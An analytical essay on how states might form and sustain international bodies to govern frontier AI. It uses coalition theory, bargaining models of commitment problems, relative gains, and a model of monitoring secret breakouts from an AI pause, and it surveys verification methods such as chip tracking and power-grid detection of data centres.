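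The size of the effect depends on x, the cost of green technology relative to the cost of using less energy. If countries value each period at 90% of the one before, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members when x = 1, but only four when x = 2. The result also requires technology that is slow to build. In *Participation and Duration of Environmental Agreements*, a reply to the original paper of the same title, Eichner and Kollenbach add a technology, such as solar panels, that countries can build before the next round of emissions. If it is cheap enough, countries no longer underinvest and the coalition shrinks to two or three members.

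A shared AI body's agreement would also be incomplete, since its members could limit large training runs more easily than spending on talent or algorithms. The climate coalition holds together because a country that leaves is hurt when the others invest less in clean energy. That threat would probably fail in an AI body, because a state that leaves in order to race gains when its rivals invest less in AI. The remaining members would also have good reason to invest more if they expected a race.

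### Ways to enlarge a coalition

A state may stay because it expects others to leave if it does. In the ten-state example, suppose a member of a coalition of six believes that if it leaves, others will follow until only three remain. It would get 3 outside instead of 3.5 inside, so it stays. By the same reasoning, a coalition of nine is also stable. Hoel and de Zeeuw caution that this deterrent may not work when countries take time to detect a departure. That could happen if a member of an AI body began racing in secret before it formally left.

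A minimum-participation clause makes the threat explicit by stating that a treaty takes effect only when enough states have joined. If the clause in the ten-state example required all ten, each state would choose between 7.5 and nothing, so all would join. But if one refused anyway, the other nine could still get 6.5 each by dropping the clause, and the tenth state knows this. Barrett observes that most treaties have more members than their clauses require, which suggests that the clauses mainly reassure states that they will not be acting alone.

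Some agreements have a similar rule for ending. An agreement on desert locusts between Afghanistan, India, Iran and Pakistan lapses if membership falls below three, unless the remaining two decide to continue. The North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty of 1911 had a harsher rule, which let any of its four parties end the whole agreement over an unresolved violation. The FAO chapter counts the treaty as a success. For AI, a clause naming particular states would be more useful than one setting a number, because the absence of the United States or China would matter far more than that of several smaller countries.

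The fur seal treaty also used side payments. Canada and Japan gave up hunting seals at sea, and under the 1957 version the United States and the Soviet Union each gave them 15% of its annual pelt harvest. The Montreal Protocol set up a fund to cover poorer members' extra costs. In both cases, the payments went to the parties that gave up the most.

In an AI body, that would usually be the leader. In the last section's example from the racing model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader that expected 0.9 from racing refused an even chance of controlling a safe shared AI. Giving the leader an 80% chance of control would be enough for both to join, because it would be worth 0.9 to the leader and leave the follower with 0.6, more than the follower expected from racing. But neither Washington nor Beijing could easily explain to its public why the other should have an 80% chance. In the ten-state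 example, side payments alone would not solve the problem, because each state would rather let the others pay.

Trade measures make it more expensive to stay out. Members of the Montreal Protocol banned trade with outsiders in the controlled chemicals, which also discouraged producers from moving abroad. In the ten-state example, a penalty of at least 1.5 on outsiders would keep all ten states in, as would a members-only benefit of the same size. An AI coalition could deny outsiders advanced chips, and Scher and colleagues would add diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, warns that severe trade restrictions may lack credibility and legitimacy. A chip embargo is most credible against a state that cannot make its own chips, so it would work better on small outsiders than on a major rival.

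Barrett suggests dividing the climate problem into separate but linked agreements instead. In AI, this might mean one agreement on safety research and another on limits to development. Fisheries agreements offer modest support for this separation. The FAO chapter quotes a specialist, Caldwell, as saying that they have had some success in joint research but run into difficulties when someone proposes regulation. A joint safety laboratory might therefore survive disagreements that would destroy a sole-developer body.

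### When outsiders lose

The climate analogy has a more basic weakness, which is that outsiders benefit when a climate coalition cuts emissions but may suffer when an AI coalition gains economic or military power. Suppose that each contribution in the ten-state example still gives every member 1 but now makes every outsider worse off by 0.5, because the coalition is using its joint work to get ahead. A member of a four-state coalition gets 1.5 but would get −1.5 if it left. Members no longer gain by leaving, and outsiders want to join, so the coalition grows until it includes all ten states.

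The outsiders could also form a coalition. If the ten states split into two blocs of five, each state gets 5 from its own bloc, contributes 2.5, and loses another 2.5 because of the rival bloc. The result is 0, the same as if nobody contributed. Stability with two blocs also requires that no member want to switch sides, which VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* calls intercoalition stability. Here a state that switched would get 1.5, so identical states would abandon one bloc for the other. But the division would last if a state lost more than 1.5 in security or independence by joining a bloc led by a rival, or if that bloc refused to admit it.

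Rival coalitions are a serious possibility for AI. An American-led body with valuable models and computing time could attract many middle-sized countries, which have little prospect of winning a race alone. China has the means and motive to build an alternative. Even states friendly to the United States may prefer a body of their own, as the European Future AI Lab shows. The members-only benefits that keep a coalition together could therefore worsen rivalry between coalitions, particularly if members use them for military purposes. Rendall and colleagues recommend bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety as an important first step. This would keep some cooperation open to both sides, though it would not prevent a rival bloc.

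The small numbers in Barrett's models are less worrying if only a few states can build frontier AI. In his theory, two states can cooperate fully, and a coalition of three could be enough if it included the right ones. However, the theory doesn't include a prize for winning a race. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which concerns AI chips with built-in means of enforcing agreements, considers a race between two major states or blocs. It concludes that an agreement is more stable the less it improves the first defector's chances of winning and the more it reduces the risk of catastrophe. A research body can easily fail the first condition, because joint work may improve one member's chances much more than another's.

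## Dividing control when research shifts power between members

Joint research that improves one member's chances more than another's also changes what each can demand from the body. States that set up a shared research body must divide board seats, votes, computing time and access to its models. Votes are the hardest to divide, because one member's gain is always another's loss. Bargaining theorists treat all these benefits as one pie, and study why states that would all gain from a division sometimes fail to agree on one, or agree and later break the agreement.

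### Why bargains fail

Fearon (1995) asked in *Rationalist Explanations for War* why rational states ever fight, since both sides could avoid the losses of war by settling beforehand. The same puzzle arises when a state chooses an expensive AI race over a joint project. Suppose the benefits of advanced AI are worth 100. If they race, the leader expects to get 60 and the follower 40, but each would lose 10 in the process. The leader would end up with 50 and the follower with 30, so both would do better in a joint project that gave the leader anything between 50 and 70 and the follower the rest.

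They may miss this bargain partly because each side knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and has reason to mislead. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan had a better army than Russia believed. Russia would not have believed Japan if it had said so, and explaining how it planned to win would have reduced Japan's chances. A state with a secret training method has the same difficulty. It could justify a larger share of the votes by revealing the method, but then the others would have it too.

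Another possible reason is that some things cannot be divided, such as control of a single very powerful AI system. Fearon doubts that this matters often, because states can usually compensate each other in other ways. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that two states could even draw lots for the prize, with the same odds that a fight would give them, and avoid the losses of fighting. In the example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, the even chance of controlling a safe shared AI is such a lottery. But the loser may refuse to accept the result, so Powell counts indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, which is Fearon's remaining explanation.

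Private information should become less of an obstacle as members of a joint laboratory work together. Powell cites Fearon's observation that after a few years of civil war, both sides usually understand each other's strength quite well. The commitment problem does not fade this way. But neither obstacle makes a breakdown certain. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a particular war breaks out partly depends on chance.

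### Holding out for a better charter

Suppose two states must choose between two founding charters. One gives votes in proportion to the computing power each member contributes, and the other gives every member an equal vote. Each state prefers a different charter, but both prefer either one to no agreement. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) models this kind of bargaining as a waiting contest in which the first state to give in gets the worse deal. Once the states agree, they face a repeated prisoner's dilemma over keeping the agreement.

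In one of Fearon's examples, each state gets 1 a year from the deal it prefers, 0 from the other deal, and −5 while there is no agreement. If both states discount the future by 10% a year, they take a year on average to agree in the slowest equilibrium, and have a 63% chance of agreeing within the first year. With a discount rate of 2%, the same formula gives an average delay of five years and only an 18% chance of agreement in the first year. States that care more about the future hold out for longer because they place more value on the later benefits of the better deal, and a year's delay matters less to them.

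In a body that is meant to last, concern for the future helps states keep an agreement, since they have more to lose if it collapses, but it also encourages them to fight harder over the terms. Those terms also affect compliance. Between two equally powerful states, an even division is easier to enforce than a lopsided one, because a state with a smaller share has more reason to cheat. A weaker state will put up with a smaller share, since it would suffer more without an agreement.

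Fearon finds this kind of waiting in the early Cold War. In 1955 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, argued that the Soviet economy could not keep up with American military production forever. He wrote that American military potential gave the United States bargaining power, and that "this is a power which should not be cheaply relinquished". A government that leads in AI could easily reason the same way. In the early 1960s, satellites began to make it possible to count missiles from space. When the two sides later negotiated the first agreement limiting strategic arms, signed in 1972, they struggled mainly over who would give way on which weapons, rather than over how to catch cheats.

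The evidence for Fearon's emphasis on bargaining is mixed. Drezner (2000) found that poor enforcement, rather than disagreement over terms, undermines joint economic sanctions. Fearon also recognizes that the serious negotiations scholars study are a biased sample. They are mostly cases in which enforcement looked manageable, because governments that expect an agreement to be unenforceable either do not negotiate seriously or sign something vague. By this reasoning, governments may have signed vague declarations on AI because they do not expect a stricter agreement to hold.

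Fearon's model also allows only two deals. If states can split the difference and know each other's costs, in theory they usually agree at once. With private information, long delays can return. In a larger group, the others can threaten to go ahead without a state that holds out, as France and Germany did when talks with Britain on the Single European Act stalled in the 1980s. That threat could work on a middle-sized country that wants access to a joint AI laboratory. It would work badly on the United States or China, because a body without either of them would leave the main rivalry in place.

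### When the leader expects to lose its lead

A charter that suits everyone at the founding may stop doing so once the balance of power changes. Powell considers rivals who repeatedly divide a stream of benefits and cannot bind themselves to future divisions. Either can use force to secure a lasting share, but doing so wastes part of the stream. If the shares they could secure by force shift too far and too fast, bargaining breaks down even though both sides know everything about each other.

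This simplified version of Powell's argument replaces war with departure from a shared AI body. Powell assumes that fighting destroys a fraction of the benefits, whereas here each side loses a fixed amount if the body splits. The body produces benefits worth 1 in every period. A leader could leave now and secure a share p of them for good, but it would lose d per period. If it waits, the share it could secure by leaving falls to p′ next period and stays there. The discount factor, δ, is the value of a period relative to the one before. All the values below are averages per period.

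1. Leaving now is worth p − d to the leader.
2. To persuade the leader to stay, the follower can offer at most everything the body produces this period, which is 1. This period has a weight of 1 − δ in the average.
3. From the next period on, the follower could leave and get 1 − p′ − d, so it will not accept less than that inside. The leader can therefore expect at most p′ + d, and these later periods have a weight of δ.
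4. The leader leaves if p − d is greater than (1 − δ) + δ(p′ + d).

If p is 0.7, d is 0.05 and δ is 0.9, leaving now is worth 0.65 to the leader. If its share is about to fall to 0.3, staying is worth at most 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415, so the leader leaves. If its share will fall only to 0.6, staying is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.685, and the follower can offer enough to keep it. With these values, the leader leaves when its share is about to fall by more than about 0.14.

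The next table shows the largest fall that a leader starting at 0.7 would accept.

| Cost of leaving (d) | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 | δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 0.15 | any | 0.35 | 0.30 |

The body is more stable when members lose more by leaving. Patience makes it less stable, although patience helps sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. A very patient leader cares little about one generous period and much more about the poorer terms that follow, so it will accept a fall of only about 2d, the combined loss to both sides from splitting up.

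The speed of the shift is just as important. With d at 0.05 and δ at 0.9 again, a fall in the leader's share from 0.7 to 0.3 would end the body if it came in one step, but the body can survive it in twenty steps of 0.02. The follower can keep the leader in by giving it 83% of the benefits in the first period, 81% in the second, and so on. No single transfer has to exceed what the body produces, and the follower still does better than it would by leaving.

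Fearon argues that a declining state can behave like this even without fearing an attack, because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have wanted to promise not to push Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans, but nobody could have held a stronger Russia to that promise. A research body's charter could guarantee the leader most of the votes forever, but once the follower could manage without the leader, it would have good reason to threaten to leave unless the others rewrote the charter.

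A short-term charter with regular renegotiation would avoid some of the trouble over the first bargain, since less would depend on it. But each renegotiation would also give the follower a chance to demand more, and the leader would expect this when deciding whether to join.

A rising member can sometimes help itself by giving up part of its new strength. Fearon points to the European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some as well. In an AI body, a rising member might pay for extra chips for the leader or accept a limit on its own national programme. These concessions are more reliable than promises because the rising member makes them before it overtakes the leader.

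The leader may also gain less by leaving than the example assumes. Knowledge spreads between AI developers even without a shared body, so a leader that left could still lose its lead. If so, its outside option is worth less than p, and it is more likely to stay. The example fits best if the leader is close enough to a decisive advance to win the race before anyone catches up.

Powell also considers states that are not single players. Suppose a state has a 60% chance of winning a race that would destroy 10% of the prize, so racing is worth 0.54 to the state as a whole. Its rival would concede up to 0.64 to avoid the race. The state's governing party enjoys 80% of the national benefits while in office and 20% in opposition. If the party has a 50% chance of staying in office under the agreement, the best deal is worth 0.32 to the party. If winning the race would raise that chance to 70%, racing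 is worth about 0.33 to the party. The party chooses the race, although the country would do better with the deal.

### How a shared laboratory can cause the shift

In the example, the leader's decline comes from outside the body. A shared laboratory can also cause such a decline by passing the leader's knowledge to members that are behind. The leader can foresee this, so it may refuse to join, or leave before it has handed over its best work.

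Fearon describes a similar problem with territory that is a source of military strength. In 1939 the Soviet Union demanded some tiny islands from Finland, supposedly to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed that Stalin would use the islands to press for more, and the two countries went to war. A small concession can be dangerous if it leaves the conceding state less able to resist the next demand.

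Powell discusses a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that affects their relative power and never fight, provided that each small concession changes the balance only slightly. The stronger state keeps asking for a little more, and the weaker one keeps conceding because the latest demand is not worth a war. War becomes a risk when one concession, such as a mountain pass, produces a sudden jump in power. In Powell's version, war destroys a fraction d of the benefits, and patient states are sure to fight if the jump is larger than d/(1 − d). If war destroys 10%, the threshold is a jump of about 11 percentage points in one side's chance of winning.

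A new training method or the weights of a leading model (the numbers it learned in training) might shift power between a laboratory's members, much as control of a mountain pass can between states. Members could release findings in small instalments to keep each shift small. But they cannot always choose the size of a discovery, and a single breakthrough may give the member that is behind most of what it lacks.

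### Sharing discoveries to prevent a race

*The IAEA Solution* shows how sharing knowledge could hold a pact together, even though it can also drive the leader out. In its model, two states accumulate knowledge about AI, and one starts some number of discoveries ahead. In every period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. Knowledge brings income, and the leader earns more from discoveries that only it has. One discovery, not known in advance, will be transformative AI. The state that makes it first gains in every later period, and the other state loses.

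Under the pact, the follower does no research of its own. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. If either state breaks the rules, both go back to racing. The leader can pursue transformative AI without competition, the follower gets a growing income from research it did not have to fund, and both face fewer accidents because only one of them is experimenting.

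Whether the pact holds depends on the gap between leader and follower and on how much ordinary advances are worth. If they are worth little, a large enough gap prevents a race, because the follower gives up or gladly accepts the leader's discoveries. If they are worth more, the gap may have to be in a middle range, and if they are valuable enough, no pact is possible. In one worked example, the harm from losing the race is four times the gain from winning it. The pact holds at a gap of two discoveries, but at one the follower prefers to race, and at three or more the leader stops sharing because it no longer worries about the follower. If the harm from losing is only as large as the gain from winning, the pact fails at every gap. High stakes help because they make the leader willing to give something up for certainty.

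Paying the follower in money is sometimes less reliable than sharing older discoveries. The leader pulls further ahead while it pays and eventually has no reason to continue. The follower expects this and refuses the deal. Sharing older discoveries preserves the follower's ability to go back to racing, which gives the leader a reason to keep its word. In some cases, the pact can survive even when the leader cannot see whether the follower is secretly doing research. It can also sometimes survive when the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered, if the leader hands over one discovery on a fixed schedule.

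The pact avoids Powell's problem by keeping the gap constant. In the simplified example's terms, p′ stays equal to p, so the leader need not leave to protect its position. A joint frontier laboratory where everyone works on the newest systems could not easily keep the gap constant. A leader-run laboratory that released its work after a delay might come closer, though it would be less of a shared body.

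The follower also has to accept that it will lose. The pact does not oblige the leader to share transformative AI after reaching it, and the follower bears the consequences of defeat from then on. This could suit a middle-sized state with little hope of winning. A government that believes it is about to catch up would be much harder to persuade, and its cooperation would matter most.

### Do states mind when a rival gains more?

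In these models, a state may worry about a rival's gains because they could hurt it later. Realists, who see international politics mainly as a contest for power, often go further and argue that states care about relative gains, meaning how much they gain compared with others. According to the Open University's *China and the USA*, states that cared only about their relative position would agree only to changes that preserved it. But it adds that even many realists expect this concern to be strong mainly between powerful, hostile rivals.

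Suppose a joint laboratory would bring the leader a gain of 4 and the follower a gain of 6. A leader that cares only about its own gain will join. If it counts half of its rival's gain as a loss to itself, its net gain is 4 − 3 = 1, and it still joins. If it counts 80% as a loss, its net gain is 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, and it refuses.

Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, argued that this concern is a serious obstacle between two states but a much smaller one among many. If the leader compares itself with four other states, only one of which joins the laboratory, the average gain of the four is 1.5. Even a leader that subtracts 80% of that average from its own gain of 4 comes out ahead, with 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. It loses some ground to its partner but gains ground on the other three. This is encouraging for a laboratory of middle-sized countries, but the two-state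 case is more relevant if governments see AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China.

Joseph Grieco, the best-known advocate of the realist view in this debate, objected that Snidal had avoided the realist argument through his assumptions (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*). He found an earlier model of Powell's more constructive, but thought it left out important reasons for states to care about relative gains.

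Fearon treats relative gains as another commitment problem. They block an agreement only if states cannot promise not to use their gains against each other and also cannot divide the gains in a way that preserves the present balance of power. He doubts that Grieco's own cases, on trade between the United States and Europe, meet the first condition. The two sides bargained hard for advantage, but there is little evidence that either expected the other to use its gains for military threats or economic extortion.

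The first condition is much easier to meet in AI, where a rival could use what it learned in a joint laboratory militarily. The second is harder to judge. Members could give the leader extra computing time to offset what the follower learns, or delay releases to keep the gap between the two steady. Both methods require members to estimate how much each discovery will help each of them, which they may not know until long after they have shared it.

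*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) objects to the whole debate. Its example is a 1993 agreement in which China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border. China kept what it had and India got less than it wanted, but relations later improved. The border terms were a matter of relative gains, and the better relations were a separate benefit that followed. In a research body, votes are like the border terms and discoveries are like the better relations. A government might therefore accept that a laboratory benefits everyone and still reject it over how the votes are divided.

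### Sharing safety without capability

Members could avoid much of this difficulty by sharing only findings that make AI safer and keeping private those that make it more powerful. In the simplified example, a finding that reduced accidents without helping the follower compete would keep the leader's share at 0.7, so the leader would have no reason to leave.

The separation would not have to be perfect. A laboratory could tolerate some leakage of capability, especially if the cost of leaving were high. With a cost of leaving of 0.05 and a discount factor of 0.9, the leader stays unless its share falls by more than about 0.14 in one step. But five findings that each lowered the leader's share by 0.03 would together exceed that limit if they arrived at the same time.

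Nuclear power provides an imperfect precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency reduces dangers that cross borders by advising states on preventing reactor accidents and protecting nuclear fuel from theft, and by helping countries with new nuclear programmes learn from those with mature ones. However, *The IAEA Solution* cites evidence that states receiving technical help with civilian nuclear activities are more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. One of the studies it cites also found that joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty makes a state less likely to start a weapons programme. Civilian assistance includes much more than safety advice, so the link between assistance and weapons is a reason for caution about sharing nuclear technology generally, but it does not show that safety advice spreads weapons.

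Some kinds of safety knowledge are easier to separate from capability knowledge than others. Sharing an accident report or a test for a dangerous ability can alert other developers to a risk without showing them how to build a better model. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful, so sharing it may help a follower commercially and militarily. Safety knowledge can also backfire by making a cautious follower bolder, as in Stafford and colleagues' model, even if it doesn't make the follower more capable.

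*The IAEA Solution* assumes that knowledge the leader has already tested carries no risk for the follower. This is plausible if the follower copies a finished design. But if the follower applies a safety method to a different and less well understood system, the method may fail, and the follower may be overconfident because it worked for the leader.

Producing the findings is also a problem, because researchers need to test advanced models, and what they see could help their own country. The Soviet Union refused American inspections for a similar reason. When an American envoy denied that inspectors would spy, Nikita Khrushchev replied that a mouse in a room with a piece of cheese will always go for the cheese. A joint safety laboratory could reduce the temptation to spy by studying older models, but it would learn less about the newest and most dangerous ones. Or each member could test its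 own models and share only the results, but the others would have to trust those results.

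## Detecting a secret breakout in time

Members that will not take each other's word need a way to detect a breakout early. The response window is the time from the start of a breakout until responding no longer helps. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) asks how much monitoring would deter a breakout, given the length of this window, and whether two rivals would pay for it. In the main example, a leader and a follower stop improving their AI for three years but continue their safety research, much as the AI Futures Project's Plan A proposes. Gan studies a pause rather than a joint laboratory, but a sole-developer body would impose a similar pause on its members' own programmes.

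### How much detection is enough

Gan gives each of the two states 1 point for surviving and another 4 for full control of the most powerful AI. If both pause or both race, they split the 4 points equally. Developing AI subtracts 0.8 points and pausing subtracts 0.2.

| What happens | Chance of catastrophe | Payoff to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (cooperation) | 10% | 2.5 |
| It advances and its rival does not respond (unanswered breakout) | 20% | 3.2 |
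| Both advance (contested race) | 40% | 1.0 |
| It waits while its rival advances | 20% | 0.6 |

For example, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5, while an unanswered breakout is worth 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both states race.

Monitoring makes cheating less attractive because a state that discovers a breakout in time can restart its own programme. The cheating state then gets 1.0 from a contested race instead of 3.2. If the chance of timely detection is q, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2q on average. This falls to 2.5, the value of cooperation, when q = (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%. Above that level cooperation is worth more, so inspectors can deter breakouts even if they would miss most of them.

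But a state that cheats anyway, perhaps because it has misjudged its chances, still has a 68% chance of success at this level of monitoring. Cutting that to 10% would take about six times as much monitoring.

### What monitoring must achieve and what states will pay

Gan measures monitoring by m, the average number of times per month that it would expose a continuing breakout. The chance of exposing one within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For this chance to reach 32%, m must be at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. With a 12-month window, m must be at least 0.032. At that minimum, inspectors would take 31 months on average to find a breakout.

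States will also accept only so much monitoring. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a contested race, and each unit of m lowers each state's payoff by 27, so neither will accept an m above 1.5/27, or about 0.056. Monitoring can be both sufficient and acceptable to states only if 0.383/w is no greater than 0.056. The window must therefore last at least 6.89 months, a threshold Gan calls the critical window.

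Even at the start, when the window is 12 months, the most detection these states would pay for gives them only a 49% chance of discovering a breakout in time. That is enough to deter a rival that calculates as the model assumes, but not enough to protect them well against one that doesn't.

### Why the window shrinks

The follower in Gan's example is six months behind, but it would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that stopped, because diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader to the follower, slows as the gap closes. Suppose the follower advances by 4.9 units a month, 1 from its own research and 3.9 from diffusion, and the gap is six months of progress, or 29.4 units. Once the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it each month. By the halfway point, diffusion supplies only 1.95 units a month. The first half of the gap takes about four months to cover and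 the second half about eight.

Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If six months is the present lead and the company relies heavily on diffusion, Gan's argument implies that it would take longer to catch up.

During a joint pause, the gap in capability stays the same, but both states keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, which doubles research capacity every year. A follower that waits before cheating therefore has more computing power to close the same gap.

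| Months into the pause | Response window in months | Monitoring needed (m) | Payoff from cooperation after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9, the last point at which cooperation can be sustained. At month 24, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but paying for it would leave each state with less than the 1.0 it could get by racing.

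An agreement could also fail because its inspection standard stayed the same. At the start of the pause, discovering a breakout after ten months would be soon enough. A year later, it would be too late, because the follower would catch up in 8.61 months. Negotiators could tighten the standard over time or restrict the growth of computing power. In this model, the time available to detect a breakout would stop shrinking if the follower's research capacity stopped growing.

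### What would give members more time

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Both states do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Restarting a programme takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower matches the leader's computing power and needs no diffusion | Never |

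Halving the cost of monitoring has the largest benefit. After month 31.8, a breakout would take longer than the time left in the three-year pause, so the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

Matched safety research makes cooperation safer. Gan lowers the chance of catastrophe under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%, which raises the value of cooperation from 2.5 to about 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting, and both states will pay more for monitoring. The critical window falls to 5.44 months.

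This result assumes that safety research lowers the risk only under cooperation, but a state that leaves a joint safety laboratory keeps what it has learned. If the research also lowered the chance of catastrophe by 3.2 percentage points in every other outcome, the same formulas would give a critical window of about 7.4 months, and cooperation would end before month 18. Safety research therefore extends the agreement only if a state is safer inside it than it would be outside with the same knowledge. Continued access to a partner's test results or incident reports might provide that extra safety.

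Similar rivals have less time to respond. A follower with as much computing power as the leader and no need for diffusion would close a six-month gap in 4.4 months. Deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example. If monitoring cost half as much as usual, the critical window would be only 3.45 months, so such rivals could at least begin an agreement.

If the two states are equally capable, a secret advance puts the cheating state ahead at once. An agreement is then possible only if a small lead is not decisive. If a breakout becomes decisive after the progress a full-speed programme would make in its first six months, cooperation can never be sustained. If it takes 12 months' worth, cooperation lasts until month 12.4.

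A joint frontier laboratory would make its members more alike by sharing its findings. According to Gan, halving the rate of diffusion would lengthen the follower's catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. A joint laboratory would speed up diffusion and shorten the catch-up time, so its members would need faster detection than states that had only agreed to pause.

### How firm these dates are

Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because Gan chose illustrative values for the national payoffs and the cost of monitoring, and took the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments. The date also depends on how much of the control the leader could expect in a contested race. If that share were 55% instead of half, the follower would gain less from cooperation, and the agreement would end at month 10.8.

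The leader can cheat too, and Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond. If that window also shrinks as computing power grows, and 12 months' worth of progress is decisive, the last supportable date moves from month 18.9 to month 12.4.

A more basic assumption is that a state loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the beginning overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts after three years and still reaches the most advanced stage first, at month 39.6. A breakout therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is itself useful, for instance if the follower can exploit it before the leader recovers.

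The payoffs also assume a much safer race than Gan's simulation, which gives an 80% chance of catastrophe if both states race from the start. With risks that high, the leader would rather wait than restart, so its threat to respond is not credible. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough to make the threat credible, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. The shrinking window is more robust than any of these dates because it follows from growing computing power and a fixed gap.

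Even when all the conditions hold, a member that expects the others to race still does best by racing, as in a stag hunt. Monitoring therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

### Inspections that reveal too much

The only downside of monitoring that Gan counts is the resources it takes. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main downside is what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying. In their model, inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. No agreement is possible if every inspection that reveals enough also reveals too much. If inspections could reveal only compliance, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

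Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to see under construction. They did not limit armies or air forces, where limits would have required inspections. Britain feared that inspectors would discover the weakness of its defences, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

Iraq suspended its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspections. The office that concealed the programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the United States was helping opponents who were trying to overthrow him. American officials took his resistance as evidence that he was hiding weapons. A government that refused to let inspectors into an AI data centre could face the same suspicion, even if it was not cheating.

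Coe and Vaynman credit satellites with making the 1972 agreement on strategic arms possible without inspections. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles needed inspections because satellites could easily miss mobile launchers. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised it could not accept them at its own sites. The final treaty allowed narrower inspections. At one missile factory, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was of a banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones.

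An AI data centre may hold model weights, training methods and military projects alongside the activity that inspectors want to check. In Gan's example, even a 12-month window cannot support an agreement if monitoring costs more than 47 per unit. The resources for monitoring already cost 27, so if exposing secrets cost each state another 20 per unit, the agreement could not begin. A neutral inspectorate could reduce this cost by reporting only whether a state was complying, but both rivals would have to trust it to keep everything else secret.

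### What inspectors could check

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the task into checking that declared computing does what its owner claims and checking that no large undeclared computing exists. It describes six largely independent methods: security features inside chips, devices that intercept data between chips, sensors that measure physical signs such as power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could start using the methods that rely on people fairly soon, although nobody knows how well they would work. The technical methods need much more research before states could rely on them against a determined cheat.

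Several weak detection methods may together be enough to deter a breakout. Three independent methods, each with a 12% chance of exposing a breakout in time, would together have a 32% chance. This calculation requires the methods to fail for different reasons. A government that controls both its data centres and its whistleblowers' safety could defeat more than one method at once.

#### Chips

Inspectors could start with the chip supply. *How to Catch a GPU*, by Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Members could therefore track new chips from the factory to a monitored building, or halt production if tracking failed. Gan's response window shortens as computing power grows, and either measure could also slow that growth.

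Existing chips are a harder problem. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others, leaving about a million unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips instead of data centres, because a state could spread its chips across many ordinary-looking sites.

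#### Data centres

Satellites can usually find a data centre with at least 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, because it uses about 10 megawatts and needs distinctive cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten find that detection quickly becomes harder below that size. A site with 100 such chips could fit in a shipping container. If a state actively conceals its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

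Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, is more optimistic about finding small sites through the electricity grid. Sixteen H100s use about as much power as 20 American households, and they draw it steadily day and night. Very few commercial buildings do that; of 796 measured buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts, only six had such a steady load. Chips hidden behind a larger customer's meter would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about 30,000 visits a year, similar to the number of workplace-safety inspections in the United States.

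This method suits a government looking for private cheats on its own territory. If the government itself were cheating, it would control the grid data, and a rival would have to demand access. That would bring back the problem of inspections that reveal too much.

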